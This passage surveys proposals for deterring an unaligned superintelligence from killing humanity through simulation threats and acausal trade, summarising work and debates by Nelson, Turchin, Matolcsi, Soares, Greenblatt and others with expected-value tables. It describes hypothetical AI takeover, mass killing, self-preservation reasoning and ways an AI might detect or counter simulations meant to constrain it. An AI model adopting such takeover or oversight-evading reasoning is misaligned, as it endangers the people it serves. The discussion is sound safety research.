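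Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, quotes another promise Nelson made at the time. In 2050, he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best on the rogue AI if he had made it in 2007, and he would then act as though he had made it. The rogue AI would not need to have read any particular offer, because it could work out the most persuasive one and expect Nelson to honour it.

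Turchin notes that the rogue AI might doubt that Nelson would have access to a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model it, or that anyone would build one at all. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson lists six other ways the plan could fail:

1. The AI destroys the world before it considers that it might be in a simulation.
2. It reasons in a way that leads it to reject the idea wrongly.
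3. Its makers are sure that their own world is real, and build that belief into it.
4. It came out of an evolutionary process that favoured acting as if the world is real.
5. It creates a large number of simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer only to things outside any simulation, or forbid it to let rewards and punishments influence it.

Nelson considered the AI irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would on average get more of what they want by taking the possibility seriously. He thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying because so much was at stake.

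### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Three weeks later, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson pointed to a similar argument about a human villain, which the philosopher Adam Elga had published in 2004 as "Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief". Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the Moon when he receives a message saying that the Earth's defenders have made an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate is sitting in a replica of the base and reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders, the defenders will treat him well, and if he doesn't, they will torture him.

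Dr. Evil can know all the facts about both men and still not know which of them he is. Philosophers call a belief about this kind of question a self-locating belief. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is either man, because their experiences are indistinguishable. He would then face a 50% chance of torture if he continued the attack, so he should surrender. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion, and Nelson guessed that Elga would not surrender in that position.

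The rogue AI's position is less clear than Dr. Evil's. Dr. Evil's duplicate already exists when the message arrives, so both men live in the same world. But if the rogue AI is real, humans have lost and nobody in its history will run the simulation that Nelson promised. The AI is therefore unsure which of two possible histories is actual, and Elga's principle of equal confidence covers only individuals within a single world. This affects how many simulations humans would need to run.

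### Capture by imagined simulators

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this kind of influence anthropic capture. "Anthropic" refers here to reasoning about one's own existence and place in the world. An AI that thinks it is probably simulated might restrain itself to please its simulators, even if it is not actually in a simulation.

If humans can influence an AI with simulations, so can anyone else who is able to run them, including hostile parties. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a misaligned AI that tells a second AI it will simulate millions of copies of the second AI in its present situation and punish those that disobey. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers an AI that people use only to make predictions. If this AI thought its data might come from a simulation, a malign superintelligence in the future could control its predictions by running many simulations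 of it and choosing what happened in them.

Turchin responded to Nelson by writing to the AIs directly. He expects any AI that wants to improve itself to read everything people have written about AI, and he worries that much of this amounts to instructions for taking over the world. His message offers about 40 arguments for sparing humanity, several of them based on simulations. For example, the AI might be in a simulation nested inside an unknown number of others, and someone might be testing whether it is benevolent. He asks it to use a millionth of its resources to act as a benevolent AI would. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, he puts this at the energy of 100,000 stars. He estimates that publishing the message raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1%.

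In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes giving an AI such beliefs as a complete worldview, called Simulation Theology. It holds that our universe is a simulation whose owner uses humanity to produce training data. If humanity died out or stopped producing useful data, the owner might end the simulation and the AI with it. The owner would tolerate some harm to people, but the AI could not know how much. The owner also sees everything, so the AI would gain nothing by deceiving people. Habdank starts from the premise that current models behave better when they believe someone is testing them, and he proposes experiments to test whether the worldview helps.

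Habdank's simulator is fictional, and a superintelligence could find out why people had taught it to believe in one. Matolcsi wants people to actually run the simulations if they get the chance, which would make the belief reasonable.

### Matolcsi's offer

The plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* begins in a future where humans have built an AI that serves them and have settled much of the universe. They then use a small part of their resources as follows:

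1. They simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world but has not yet built far more intelligent successors. If computers can't manage this, humans can set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars and watch them with tiny robots.
2. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, they observe what it does. The approved conduct is to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise to leave people unharmed.
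3. The AI must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may intervene only as much as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out.
4. The humans running the simulation check, with the help of their own superintelligent AI, that this commitment will bind the AI and all its successors. If it will, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets. It can use these as it likes, within limits such as not torturing anyone.
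5. If the AI harms people, or starts investigating whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself, they stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

The third step needs a deadline because an AI in the real world could otherwise leave people alone for a while, build a much better mind, work out that nobody was simulating it and then kill everyone. It would also become more confident that its world was real as it spread through space, because simulators would be unlikely to create such a large world just to test it. With the deadline, it would already have bound itself by then to leave the Earth to humans, though it would be free to conquer the rest of the universe.

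The AI might find it difficult to change itself so reliably, and Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed. He thinks this would require little extra work, since the AI would want to solve the same problem before building any successor.

He also sets out what he would pay for less complete mercy:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alive and free | 10 planets, less a deduction for those it killed while taking over |
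| Also improves the Earth in ways people then and now would accept | 10 more |
| Permanently leaves only some people alive and free | 2 |
| Kills everyone but runs scans of their brains in a virtual world | at most 2 |

The deduction would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. If using nuclear weapons on a large country made an AI more likely to win control of the universe, losing a few planets would not deter it. Matolcsi acknowledges that his plan does not solve this problem.

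He would also reward AIs that never took over. If a capable AI in a simulation chose not to scheme and let its makers train it to share their values, the simulators would save a copy from before that training. They would later revive the copy and reward it at least as much as they would reward an AI that took over and then handed power to an AI serving humans. Otherwise, the rewards would give AIs a reason to seize power.

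### What the AI expects to gain

Let p be the probability that a paperclip maximiser is in one of these simulations, and suppose for now that its world is otherwise real. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is simulated and loses it one if it isn't, so its expected gain is

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 planets

If running brain scans takes almost no resources, killing everyone and keeping the scans has an expected gain of up to 2p.

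| Chance that the AI is simulated | Gain from sparing people | Gain from keeping only scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.89 planets | +0.02 |
| 5% | −0.45 | +0.10 |
| 10% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 50% | +4.50 | +1.00 |
| 90% | +8.90 | +1.80 |

For the AI, sparing people is better than killing them if p is above one in eleven, or about 9%, and better than keeping only their scans if p is above one in nine, or about 11%. The reward for scans therefore gives an AI that is 10% sure it is simulated a reason to keep only scans of people rather than spare them. Without that reward, this AI would spare people, but one that was only 5% sure would have no reason to preserve anything.

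These figures assume that every simulator rewards mercy. Suppose instead that r is the probability that the AI is in a simulation that rewards mercy, b is the probability that its world is real, and any other simulators don't care what it does. If simulated paperclips are worthless to the AI, it loses nothing by being merciful in a simulation where mercy goes unrewarded. Its expected gain from mercy is 10r − b, which is positive when r is more than a tenth of b. An AI that assigned a 30% probability to its world being real, 66% to being in a simulation with indifferent simulators and 4% to being in one that rewards mercy would therefore spare people.

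An AI that cares only about surviving, or about finishing some limited task, could give people much more. Matolcsi would ask it to build a successor that served humans but protected the original AI, and to hand over power. A simulated AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that only spared people would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them needlessly would have at most a 25% chance.

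Suppose, for illustration, that such an AI in the real world is certain to survive if it keeps power and 95% likely to survive if it hands power over. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is simulated, its overall chance of survival is 97.5% if it hands over power, 75% if it keeps power but spares people, and at most 62.5% if it harms them. Handing over power is the safest choice whenever p, the probability that it is simulated, is above one in eleven.

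Matolcsi suggests several ways to stop an AI from concluding that humans never had a chance of succeeding, and so could not be simulating it. Some of the simulated civilisations could be less competent than ours, so that an AI on Earth would suspect that more capable humans existed elsewhere. Others could live in a much smaller universe, which would suggest that the simulators had resources to spare. The simulators could also tamper with an AI's thinking so that it underestimated humanity's chances. An AI in the real world that reached a low estimate would then have to wonder whether someone had done this to it. Matolcsi is not sure this last method would be ethical.

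### Whether the number of simulations matters

Suppose humans had a 1% chance of building an AI that served them, and would have run ten simulations if they had succeeded. An unaligned AI might count every AI that could be in its position and weight each by the chance that it exists. The ten simulated AIs would then have a total weight of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the real one a weight of 0.99, so p would be 0.1/1.09, or about 9.2%, which is just enough to make mercy better than killing everyone. With a thousand simulations, p would be about 91%.

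Elga's principle doesn't require the AI to count in this way, because the simulated AIs and the real one are in different possible histories. The AI could reason instead that it would find itself in this position whether humans had succeeded or failed, so p is still 1%. On this view, a million simulations would be no more persuasive than one. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct and humans succeed in some branches, both histories exist, and the AI's situation is more like Dr. Evil's. The AI would still have to decide how to weight the branches.

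Even if the AI counts simulations, their number makes no difference to a paperclip maximiser when the total reward is fixed. More simulations make it more confident that it is simulated, but they also reduce each simulated AI's share of the reward, and the two effects cancel out. With a 1% chance of human success and a total reward of T planets, sparing people is worthwhile if 0.01 × T is greater than 0.99. A reward of 100 planets is enough, whether humans give all 100 to one AI or ten each to ten AIs.

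Several commenters made this objection to Matolcsi's post, including Soares, who thought the simulations and their number added nothing to the argument. Another wrote that an AI with a good decision theory would simply do whatever led to the most paperclips overall. Matolcsi agreed this was true of an ideal maximiser, but he was not convinced that the first AI to take over would be one. An AI that cared about its own future would be much more influenced by a 99.99% chance of being simulated than by a 1% chance, and dividing the same reward among a million simulations would use few extra resources.

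The number of copies also matters to anyone who values what happens inside the simulations. Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that most copies of us may live in fairly short-lived simulations. If so, helping people and animals now could be worth far more than it seems to altruists who think such help matters mainly through its effects over the next few billion years. The paperclip maximiser in Matolcsi's example has no such reason to care about simulated worlds, because what it values is the ten planets outside them.

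### Telling a simulation from reality

A correspondent of Nelson's suggested that an AI could use more and more computing power to find out whether its world had a limit. The simulators would have to deter it from trying, or fake the results. Matolcsi's rule against testing is meant as a deterrent. An AI that runs such a test loses ten planets if it is simulated and keeps one if it isn't, so the test is no better than killing everyone. An AI that was at least 10% sure it was simulated would do better to commit to sparing its makers without running the test.

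The rule helps less when the AI comes across evidence without looking for it. It might work out, for example, that no computer in its universe could run such a detailed simulation. Matolcsi replies that this would reveal little about the world outside the simulation, which could have different laws of physics and far more powerful computers. Simulators could also interfere with the AI's senses and thoughts. He finds it hard to see how a young AI could become confident that its world was real.

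A commenter argued that an ideal reasoner could work out that its world was real. Simulators can only guess at the details of histories they never saw, so nearly all of their simulations would differ from any real history. An ideal reasoner that found no such differences could conclude that its world was real. The commenter admitted that the argument might not apply to limited minds, which could not detect such small differences. Young AIs would be limited in this way, which is another reason for Matolcsi's early deadline.

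Soares agreed that it would be hard to fool a superintelligence about this, but thought that the simulators might not need to. They could look for real planets in their own territory where a young civilisation was about to lose control of its AI. They could then openly offer the AI one star in exchange for its makers, and give the makers another star. Soares had also argued that simulators could not aim their simulations precisely enough at real AIs, but he withdrew this argument after a private discussion with Matolcsi. Matolcsi still wanted some simulations as well, because an AI might eventually discover that there were no friendly aliens within reach.

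### Why simulators would want mercy

Michael Vassar told Nelson in 2007 that an AI might have reasons, unknown to us, to think it was in another type of simulation, where friendliness was not the best policy. It might also act on a tiny chance of an infinite reward, either in an unlikely type of simulation or in the real world. If c is the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose owners would give it ten planets for being ruthless, its expected gain from mercy becomes 10(r − c) − b. For mercy to be the better choice, simulators who reward it must be more likely than simulators who reward ruthlessness, by at least a tenth of the probability that the AI's world is real.

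Matolcsi expects the margin to be large enough. To an AI that has just taken over the Earth, descendants of the people who lived through the takeover would be obvious candidates for wanting to simulate it. Those descendants could be humans or unaligned AIs, but he thinks humans would have at least as much reason to run the simulation. He published his proposal partly so that an AI could read it and see that some humans meant to carry it out. He concedes that the Earth could be simulated for so many other reasons that the AI would give up trying to please anyone.

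The AI wouldn't need a complete account of human values to know what to do. During training, it learned to predict which actions people would reward, and Matolcsi thinks working out what human simulators want is a similar task. The simulators would ask only for people to be left alive and free, which is much easier to describe than an ideal future.

Turchin adds that killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind if it later finds a good reason. This gives an uncertain AI a reason to wait, but it doesn't support Matolcsi's plan as a whole. To behave as the plan requires, the AI must give up the option of changing its mind, so an AI that wanted to keep that option would refuse.

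Tom Davidson suggests that a simulation could be used for acausal trade whatever its owners made it for. In *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* (2026), he points out that our world seems to be at the stage just before civilisations become able to make binding deals. A simulation of it would show who gained power after advanced AI arrived, what they valued and whether they wanted to trade. Someone who ran it for entertainment could sell this information to neighbours interested in trade. A simulated AI's conduct could then affect how these neighbours treated similar AIs elsewhere, even if its own simulators had no interest in mercy. But the buyers would want to know whether the AI kept its bargains, and would reward it for sparing humans only if somebody they traded with cared about humans.

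Commenters doubted that such sales would be automatic, since people often produce useful information without selling it. Simulations made for entertainment might also favour dramatic outcomes, which would make them less informative. Another commenter objected that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to rely on samples. Each civilisation could then benefit from trade without contributing, and trade might collapse. One reply was that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would on average have a million simulators. The civilisations could all agree to reward only those that were generous to the ones they simulated. Nobody showed how civilisations that never communicate would settle on this arrangement.

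An AI might also ignore simulators. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) observes that an AI would have a reason to behave if it were convinced that simulators would penalise it for misbehaving, but that it might decide it would achieve more by pursuing its goals directly. Matolcsi compares an AI that ignores simulators to shrewd politicians who would never take such an argument seriously. He guesses that such an AI would be less likely to manage a complicated takeover, though he doesn't rule it out.

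### Counter-simulations

One commenter proposed that a victorious AI could also run simulations. After killing everyone, it could simulate many young AIs in its former position, so that its younger self would expect to be in one of these simulations rather than one run by humans. Because the AI is more likely than humans to end up controlling the universe, it would need fewer simulations to have the same effect. Suppose humans have a 0.1% chance of winning and would run a million simulations if they won. If the AI would run about 100,000 whenever it won, a young AI could be 99% sure that humans were not simulating it. The AI's simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI.

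A young maximiser in a counter-simulation gets the same result whatever it does, so it can ignore that possibility. Its decision still depends on whether 10r is greater than b, and the counter-simulations don't change that because they reduce r and b in the same proportion.

The victorious AI could try to change that by rewarding simulated AIs for being ruthless. Matolcsi replies that it would have to offer more than humanity, and some humans would give far more than one planet to save the Earth. A paperclip maximiser that offered planets to copies of itself would also be offering them little, because it would have used those planets for paperclips anyway.

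Counter-simulations could have more effect on an AI that cares about its own survival. It might plan to conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy exist permanently. Matolcsi says he doesn't know whether such an AI would prefer this plan to handing power to humans, but he thinks it would still have a reason to leave people alive, which it could do while conquering everything beyond the Earth. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a human simulation, a 79% chance that it is in one of its own and a 1% chance that its world is real. Assuming it is sure to survive in the last two cases, its overall chance of survival is 90% if it spares people and at most 85% if it doesn't.

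### AIs that want only a high score

Some AIs might have no use for ten planets. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a post called *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* A reward-seeker is an AI that wants a high score on the task it is currently doing. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Mallen published that May, warns that remote incentives might sway such AIs even if nobody infiltrated the project running them. Many reward-seekers would settle for very little, so other AIs or people who wanted power could manipulate them with small rewards.

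That also makes reward-seekers promising targets for a plan like Matolcsi's. A simulator could offer one a perfect score for leaving people alone, and the number of simulations would matter because the AI would care only about its own score. But someone with worse intentions could make the same kind of offer. The Redwood post therefore suggests that developers try to produce AIs that respond only to incentives from the developers themselves. If that worked, it would protect people from hostile simulators, but friendly ones would lose their influence too.

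### The beings inside

Matolcsi's plan would create whole worlds in which AIs seize power and some of them start killing people. He proposes that everyone the simulators create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated people and animals to be either actors from outside who had agreed to take part or philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like conscious beings but experience nothing. If an AI could detect the difference, the simulators would have to create conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for whatever they had suffered. Matolcsi acknowledges that not everyone thinks such compensation is always possible.

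The simulators can't use an actor in place of the AI or make sure that the simulated AI feels nothing, because if they never simulated conscious AIs, a conscious AI in the real world could infer that it wasn't simulated and would have no reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi therefore wants the simulators to treat even a ruthless AI well enough that it is glad to have existed, usually by giving it a computer to run on. There is a separate dispute about whether an AI could still regard the plan as a threat.

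The rule about being glad to exist means the plan might not deter a miserable AI. Training might accidentally produce an AI that was constantly miserable but still wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. It could reason that decent simulators would never have created it, so its world must be real and it could safely kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this risk rather than create miserable beings on purpose. He also warns that an AI in a simulation must not create a miserable being to see whether anyone steps in, since that would count as testing.

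Some AIs might want things that no decent simulator would provide, such as ten planets on which to do something atrocious. Matolcsi would try to find a substitute that the AI valued as much. For example, he might offer an AI that loved hunting foxes 30 planets with robot foxes that felt nothing, instead of ten with real ones. If no acceptable substitute existed, the AI would have nothing to gain by cooperating and might destroy the Earth.

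## Who could pay for a civilisation's survival, and at what price

Soares thought the simulations added nothing to Matolcsi's proposal. Without them, the proposal is a trade in which someone elsewhere gives an unaligned AI more of what it wants, on condition that it spares its makers. This can only work if those offering the trade have enough resources to compensate the AI for what it would give up by sparing its makers, and care enough to use them this way.

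### What sparing humans would cost

An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, which would leave the Earth in the dark. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the AI would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of that energy by leaving a gap wide enough to keep the Earth in sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would say no, and Yudkowsky expects the AI to refuse too. But Arnault would presumably hand over $77 for something he valued at $100, so by the same comparison the AI might spare the Earth if someone offered it something it valued more than the lost energy.

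The Earth's sunlight is an even smaller share of everything the AI could reach. Soares puts a star system at about one part in 10^24 of the reachable universe, so the Earth's sunlight would be about 4.5 parts in 10^34 of it.

An AI could lose far more through delay. The quickest way to launch probes into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would probably make it uninhabitable. An AI that left people alive might have to start more slowly, and the expansion of the universe would meanwhile carry some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Aliens expanding towards the Earth could take more. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would already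 have arrived, so he puts the loss from a year's delay at one part in a hundred million at most.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would take more resources, but probably still less than a billionth of what the AI would eventually have. Killing everyone and running scans of their brains might take only a trillionth.

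| What the AI gives up | Share of the universe-shard |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10^-34 |
| One star system | 10^-24 |
| Enough to run scans of everyone's brains | about 10^-12 |
| One month, on Ord's estimate | 2 × 10^-11 |
| One year, on Ord's estimate | 2 × 10^-10 |
| One year, on Matolcsi's upper bound | 10^-8 |

An AI that cared about losing three galaxies would not accept the ten planets Matolcsi first offered, so he would find out how much it expected to lose and give it considerably more.

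The delay might be short. Matolcsi points out that a sensible AI would want to be sure it could trust its probes before sending them to distant galaxies. If that took a long time anyway, it could use the time to build its factories on Mars. Buck, a commenter, added that the AI could put off deciding about the sunlight until it was clever enough to judge whether anyone would compensate it. Greenblatt replied that most of the expected loss comes earlier, while the AI is still growing.

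Another commenter, Habryka, thought Matolcsi was ignoring a larger potential loss. People left alive might build a second AI, and any delay gives rivals more time to appear. If sparing people added even a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the expected loss would be 100 times Matolcsi's upper bound for a year's delay. Greenblatt's notes mention two further cases in which sparing people could mean giving up far more. The AI might be impatient and value a month now far more than a few distant galaxies. Or several AIs might be racing and unable to agree on a truce, so any that slowed down to protect people could lose much of its share.

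### What the survivors would have to pay

The most obvious buyers are the survivors, the people in branches where humans built an AI that served them. Their branches have a share w of the total measure, and the branches where an unaligned AI took over have the remaining 1 − w. For each planet that an unaligned AI spares in its own branch, the survivors use x planets in theirs for whatever that AI wants.

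Suppose the AI is a paperclip maximiser that cares about paperclips in every branch, in proportion to the branch's measure. Sparing a planet loses it 1 − w planets and gains it w × x. It breaks even when the two are equal, so the survivors have to pay at least

x = (1 − w) / w

The same formula works for delay. If the AI loses a share c of its universe-shard by sparing people, the survivors have to give up at least c × (1 − w) / w of theirs.

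| Measure of surviving branches (w) | Planets paid per planet spared | Share paid for a year's delay (Ord) | Share paid for a year's delay (Matolcsi's bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 × 10^-10 | 10^-8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 × 10^-9 | 9 × 10^-8 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2 × 10^-7 | 10^-5 |
| 2^-75 | 3.8 × 10^22 | more than they own | more than they own |

Matolcsi expects that people who remember fearing for their families would together easily contribute a ten-millionth of humanity's resources. If everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe-shard, 80 people would own a hundred-millionth of it. On Ord's estimate, the survivors' budget of one ten-millionth would cover a year's delay if w were above about 0.2%. On Matolcsi's upper bound, w would have to be above 9%.

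Lucius Bushnaq, a commenter who doubted that the simulations would help, reached a similar result by imagining two people dividing a pie. If one of them would win a fight over it with probability p, that person can expect to negotiate a share roughly proportional to p. Bushnaq saw no reason why humanity's share should be enough for a billion years of survival instead of a year or an hour. Greenblatt thought one part in a hundred million would probably be enough to keep people alive. He also guessed that evolved creatures, as opposed to unaligned AIs, end up controlling about half of all resources.

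The survivors can offer only the resources they have won, so if humans lose everywhere, no human survivor has anything to trade. Habryka therefore said that such trades can multiply the value of success but cannot replace it.

### How rare the survivors might be

As Soares had objected, people's uncertainty is a poor guide to how the branches divide, so w could be far from the odds they would give themselves. If building a friendly AI is far beyond humans, only quantum luck separates the branches that survive from the rest. Soares imagines that success would have required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to all go the right way. The surviving branches would then have 2^-75 of the measure, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. The survivors would struggle to get even a single star in exchange for all their matter.

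Soares later explained that 2^-75 was the threshold at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not his estimate of their measure. His argument depends on how long ago the survivors' branches split from ours. Branches that split shortly before the disaster contain the same people, who would care about their other selves, but almost all of those people are dead too. Branches that split long ago include more survivors, but they have an enormous number of failed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

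Matolcsi found it hard to believe that a few years could be so thoroughly decided in advance. Quantum chance affects who falls ill, which scandals end careers, and possibly whether a war halts computer chip production. He also thought the figure was inconsistent with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. If 75 lucky events could barely change the outcome, one person's career could hardly change it either, and Soares would do more good by buying anti-malaria bed nets.

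Greenblatt put numbers to this argument. He guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether he was born, so one event can change the odds by about one in ten billion, and 75 events should change them by at least that much. For branches that parted only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined that about ten events might spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. On the same assumptions, that week would reduce the risk by about one in ten trillion, which is still nearly four billion times 2^-75.

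Soares answered that people should try to save the world even if physics has already settled whether they will succeed, as long as they don't know the outcome. He is motivated by the worlds where the outcome is close enough for his work to matter. But if the Earth is in as bad a position as it looks to him, his best guess was that saving it would take more than 75 lucky events from 2024 onwards. He agreed that 75 would very likely be enough if they began 50 years earlier, because the events could then change who was born.

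Both sides could be right. Greenblatt admitted that his calculation was messy because it averages over worlds where Soares's work helps and worlds where it can't. The average could be one in ten billion even if the figure in the worlds where it can't help were far smaller. If w were one in ten billion, the survivors could afford to pay ten billion planets for each planet spared, but by Ord's estimate, paying for a year's delay would cost twice what they owned.

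How much the survivors would care is also unclear. Greenblatt points out that many people are over 50, so they were already alive when branches split off 35 years ago, and he expects them to care about other versions of themselves and their children. Soares thinks people can be very particular about who counts as the same person. He once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and feel sad that a different person would get to eat it.

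Matolcsi suggested that people who resolve to pay if they survive are partly responsible for their own rescue, since their decision is evidence that others like them will pay. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The two may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from a very different civilisation, but not for people with the same genes and similar lives, whose decisions should be much more closely linked to ours.

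### Finding the right AI to pay

Survivors must also decide which AI's goals to serve. Unaligned AIs could want paperclips, gold obelisks or many other things. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify what such an AI wants. There would then be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible AIs, and giving each of them ten planets would take far more planets than the reachable universe contains.

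Matolcsi replied that the survivors in each branch could use a quantum random process to pick one possible kind of AI and pay only that kind. If there are N equally likely kinds of AI, each takes over in (1 − w)/N of the measure and receives payment in w/N of it. N cancels out, so the price is still (1 − w)/w planets.

This only works if the survivors pick AIs about as often as those AIs really occur. Let f be the fraction of the payments that go to AIs that actually took over somewhere, with the rest going to AIs that merely seemed plausible. The price then rises to

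x = (1 − w) / (w × f)

Soares suspected that f might be tiny. He imagined gas that starts compressed in the corner of a box and then bounces around for 13 billion years. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but very hard to pick out one that could have come from that corner. Survivors would have similar trouble working out which civilisations had existed and lost. If a billionth of branches survived and the survivors' guesses were 50 bits too vague, w × f would be about 2^-80, and they couldn't buy a star. Soares thought the guesses could easily be 1,000 bits too vague.

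Turchin thought the errors would balance out, because a wrong model of one civilisation would be a correct model of another. Survivors would then accidentally rescue civilisations that others had meant to save. He put the chance of building a friendly AI at roughly 10%, so he would give up about ten planets for each one spared. But this reply works only if the wrong models usually match some civilisation that exists, which Soares doubted.

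Soares withdrew this argument after his private discussion with Matolcsi. He came to agree that if the simulations are convincing, an AI should accept the offer even when the survivors rarely guess correctly. The AI can't tell whether it really took over or the survivors made it up, and across all these cases AIs end up with more if they accept. This also requires that the AIs be unable to find any telltale difference between the goals of real and invented AIs.

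### Rival bids

Other AIs might also want to trade with the one that took over the Earth. In Soares's example, an AI in another branch offers to turn two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser will turn one planet into staples. If the maximiser could trade any of its planets at that rate, sparing the Earth would mean giving up two planets' worth of paperclips instead of one, and human survivors would have to offer it twice as much.

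Rival offers of this kind raise the price of every planet equally. They would price humans out only if someone else wanted Earth in particular, and Matolcsi expects few others to. Humans would give up a galaxy to protect the planet they love, but a typical AI has nothing on Earth that it wants to protect. If it wants staples, for example, they can be made on any other planet.

A commenter called TsviBT worried that another civilisation that might have evolved on Earth could outbid humans. Suppose that, from the Triassic period onwards, relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of evolving into a civilisation with its own friendly AI. Humans might appear in only 5% of branches from that point, and build a friendly AI in only 0.01% of all branches. The crocodiles would then have 2,000 times as much to trade with. An unaligned AI might work out what they wanted and ignore the humans.

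Matolcsi doubted that such creatures would care much about what happened to their less intelligent relatives. In a similar exchange about crows, he noted that no crow had ever feared losing a war to the primates and wished for a rescue plan. Humans who live through the arrival of superintelligent AI may remember that fear. So even if human bidders were poorer than the crocodiles, they could still offer more for this planet.

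Some bidders might want the people themselves. Greenblatt considered aliens who would spend vast resources to perform rituals on the original civilisation, but he doubted that they would win the bidding. If they accepted scans of people instead, the AI could copy the scans for free and satisfy several buyers at once, though people might object to what some buyers did with the copies.

### Insurance between civilisations

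The rescuers might be aliens. Greenblatt supposed that evolved creatures keep control of their AIs in 1% of the multiverse, by measure, and spend a millionth of their resources on saving others. That comes to one part in a hundred million overall, enough to meet Matolcsi's upper bound for a year's delay. Soares accepted the 1% for the sake of argument, though he doubted that humans keep control that often, even counting every branch since 12,000 years ago. But he expected successful civilisations to rescue others like themselves first, and he saw nothing in decision theory that obliged them to save reckless strangers.

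Greenblatt offered a reason based on insurance. A civilisation that has not yet studied the dangers of AI doesn't know how well it will handle them. It would gladly join an agreement in which every civilisation in the same position promises a thousandth of its resources if it succeeds. The successful members would offer these resources to the AIs of those that failed, in return for sparing them. They would help only civilisations that would have kept the same promise.

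Soares objected that competent civilisations could study their own chances a little longer and leave the pool, just as people would refuse to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who has a large tumour in his throat. Others might donate to his medical bills, but that would be charity. The smoker could argue that they would all have wanted insurance before anyone looked for tumours, but the others could answer that they don't smoke.

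Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before his first cigarette. He compared leaving the pool to refusing to pay in a counterfactual mugging after seeing how the coin landed. Suppose each planet thinks it has a 50% chance of losing control of its AI, and could find out whether the true risk is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Every planet would rather make the agreement before finding out. An updateless agent would then keep the agreement even if its own risk turned out to be the lower one.

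Soares did not accept that logical decision theory depends on promises made in ignorance. He would pay Parfit's driver because, when he imagines refusing at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert. A competent civilisation could similarly reward those who might have saved it in branches where its own history went wrong. It would have much less reason to spend resources on saving a species that can't observe it or respond to what it does. To Soares, the proposed insurance looks like a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print, and competent civilisations would be right to be suspicious of it.

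Greenblatt answered that the pool could consist entirely of civilisations that look as competent as ours does now, so nobody would need to trick a more competent one into joining. If each has an 85% chance of losing control, it would be surprising if fewer than one in a thousand kept it. He expected at least that many to survive even if friendly AI turned out to be very difficult, and thought they would have enough resources to rescue the others.

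Soares calculated what the pool could offer on similar assumptions. Each member promises a millionth of its resources, one member in a thousand survives, and the AI charges 1,000 times the basic price to cover distance, transaction costs and competing offers. The pool can then offer the AI a trillionth of a universe-shard. On the estimates above, that is enough for brain scans, but at Ord's rate it would cover less than two days' delay. Greenblatt's larger premium of a thousandth would raise the offer to a billionth, enough for five years' delay at Ord's rate, or about five weeks on Matolcsi's upper bound.

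A pool that could pay only part of the price might buy survival in some branches. Soares imagines the AI tossing quantum coins and sparing humans in just enough branches to match the payment. If the price were 2 × 10^-10 and the pool offered 10^-12, the AI would spare them in one branch out of 200. He also thinks distant rescuers might avoid the expense of trading with the AI by simulating the lost civilisation themselves.

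The insurance is least reliable if all its members fail for the same reason. Building a friendly AI might be beyond any civilisation at roughly our level, in which case nearly all the members would make claims and almost none could pay. Updateless AIs might still count the payments they would have received had the problem been easier, but that might require them to be updateless about logic, which is one of the unsolved problems on Dai's list.

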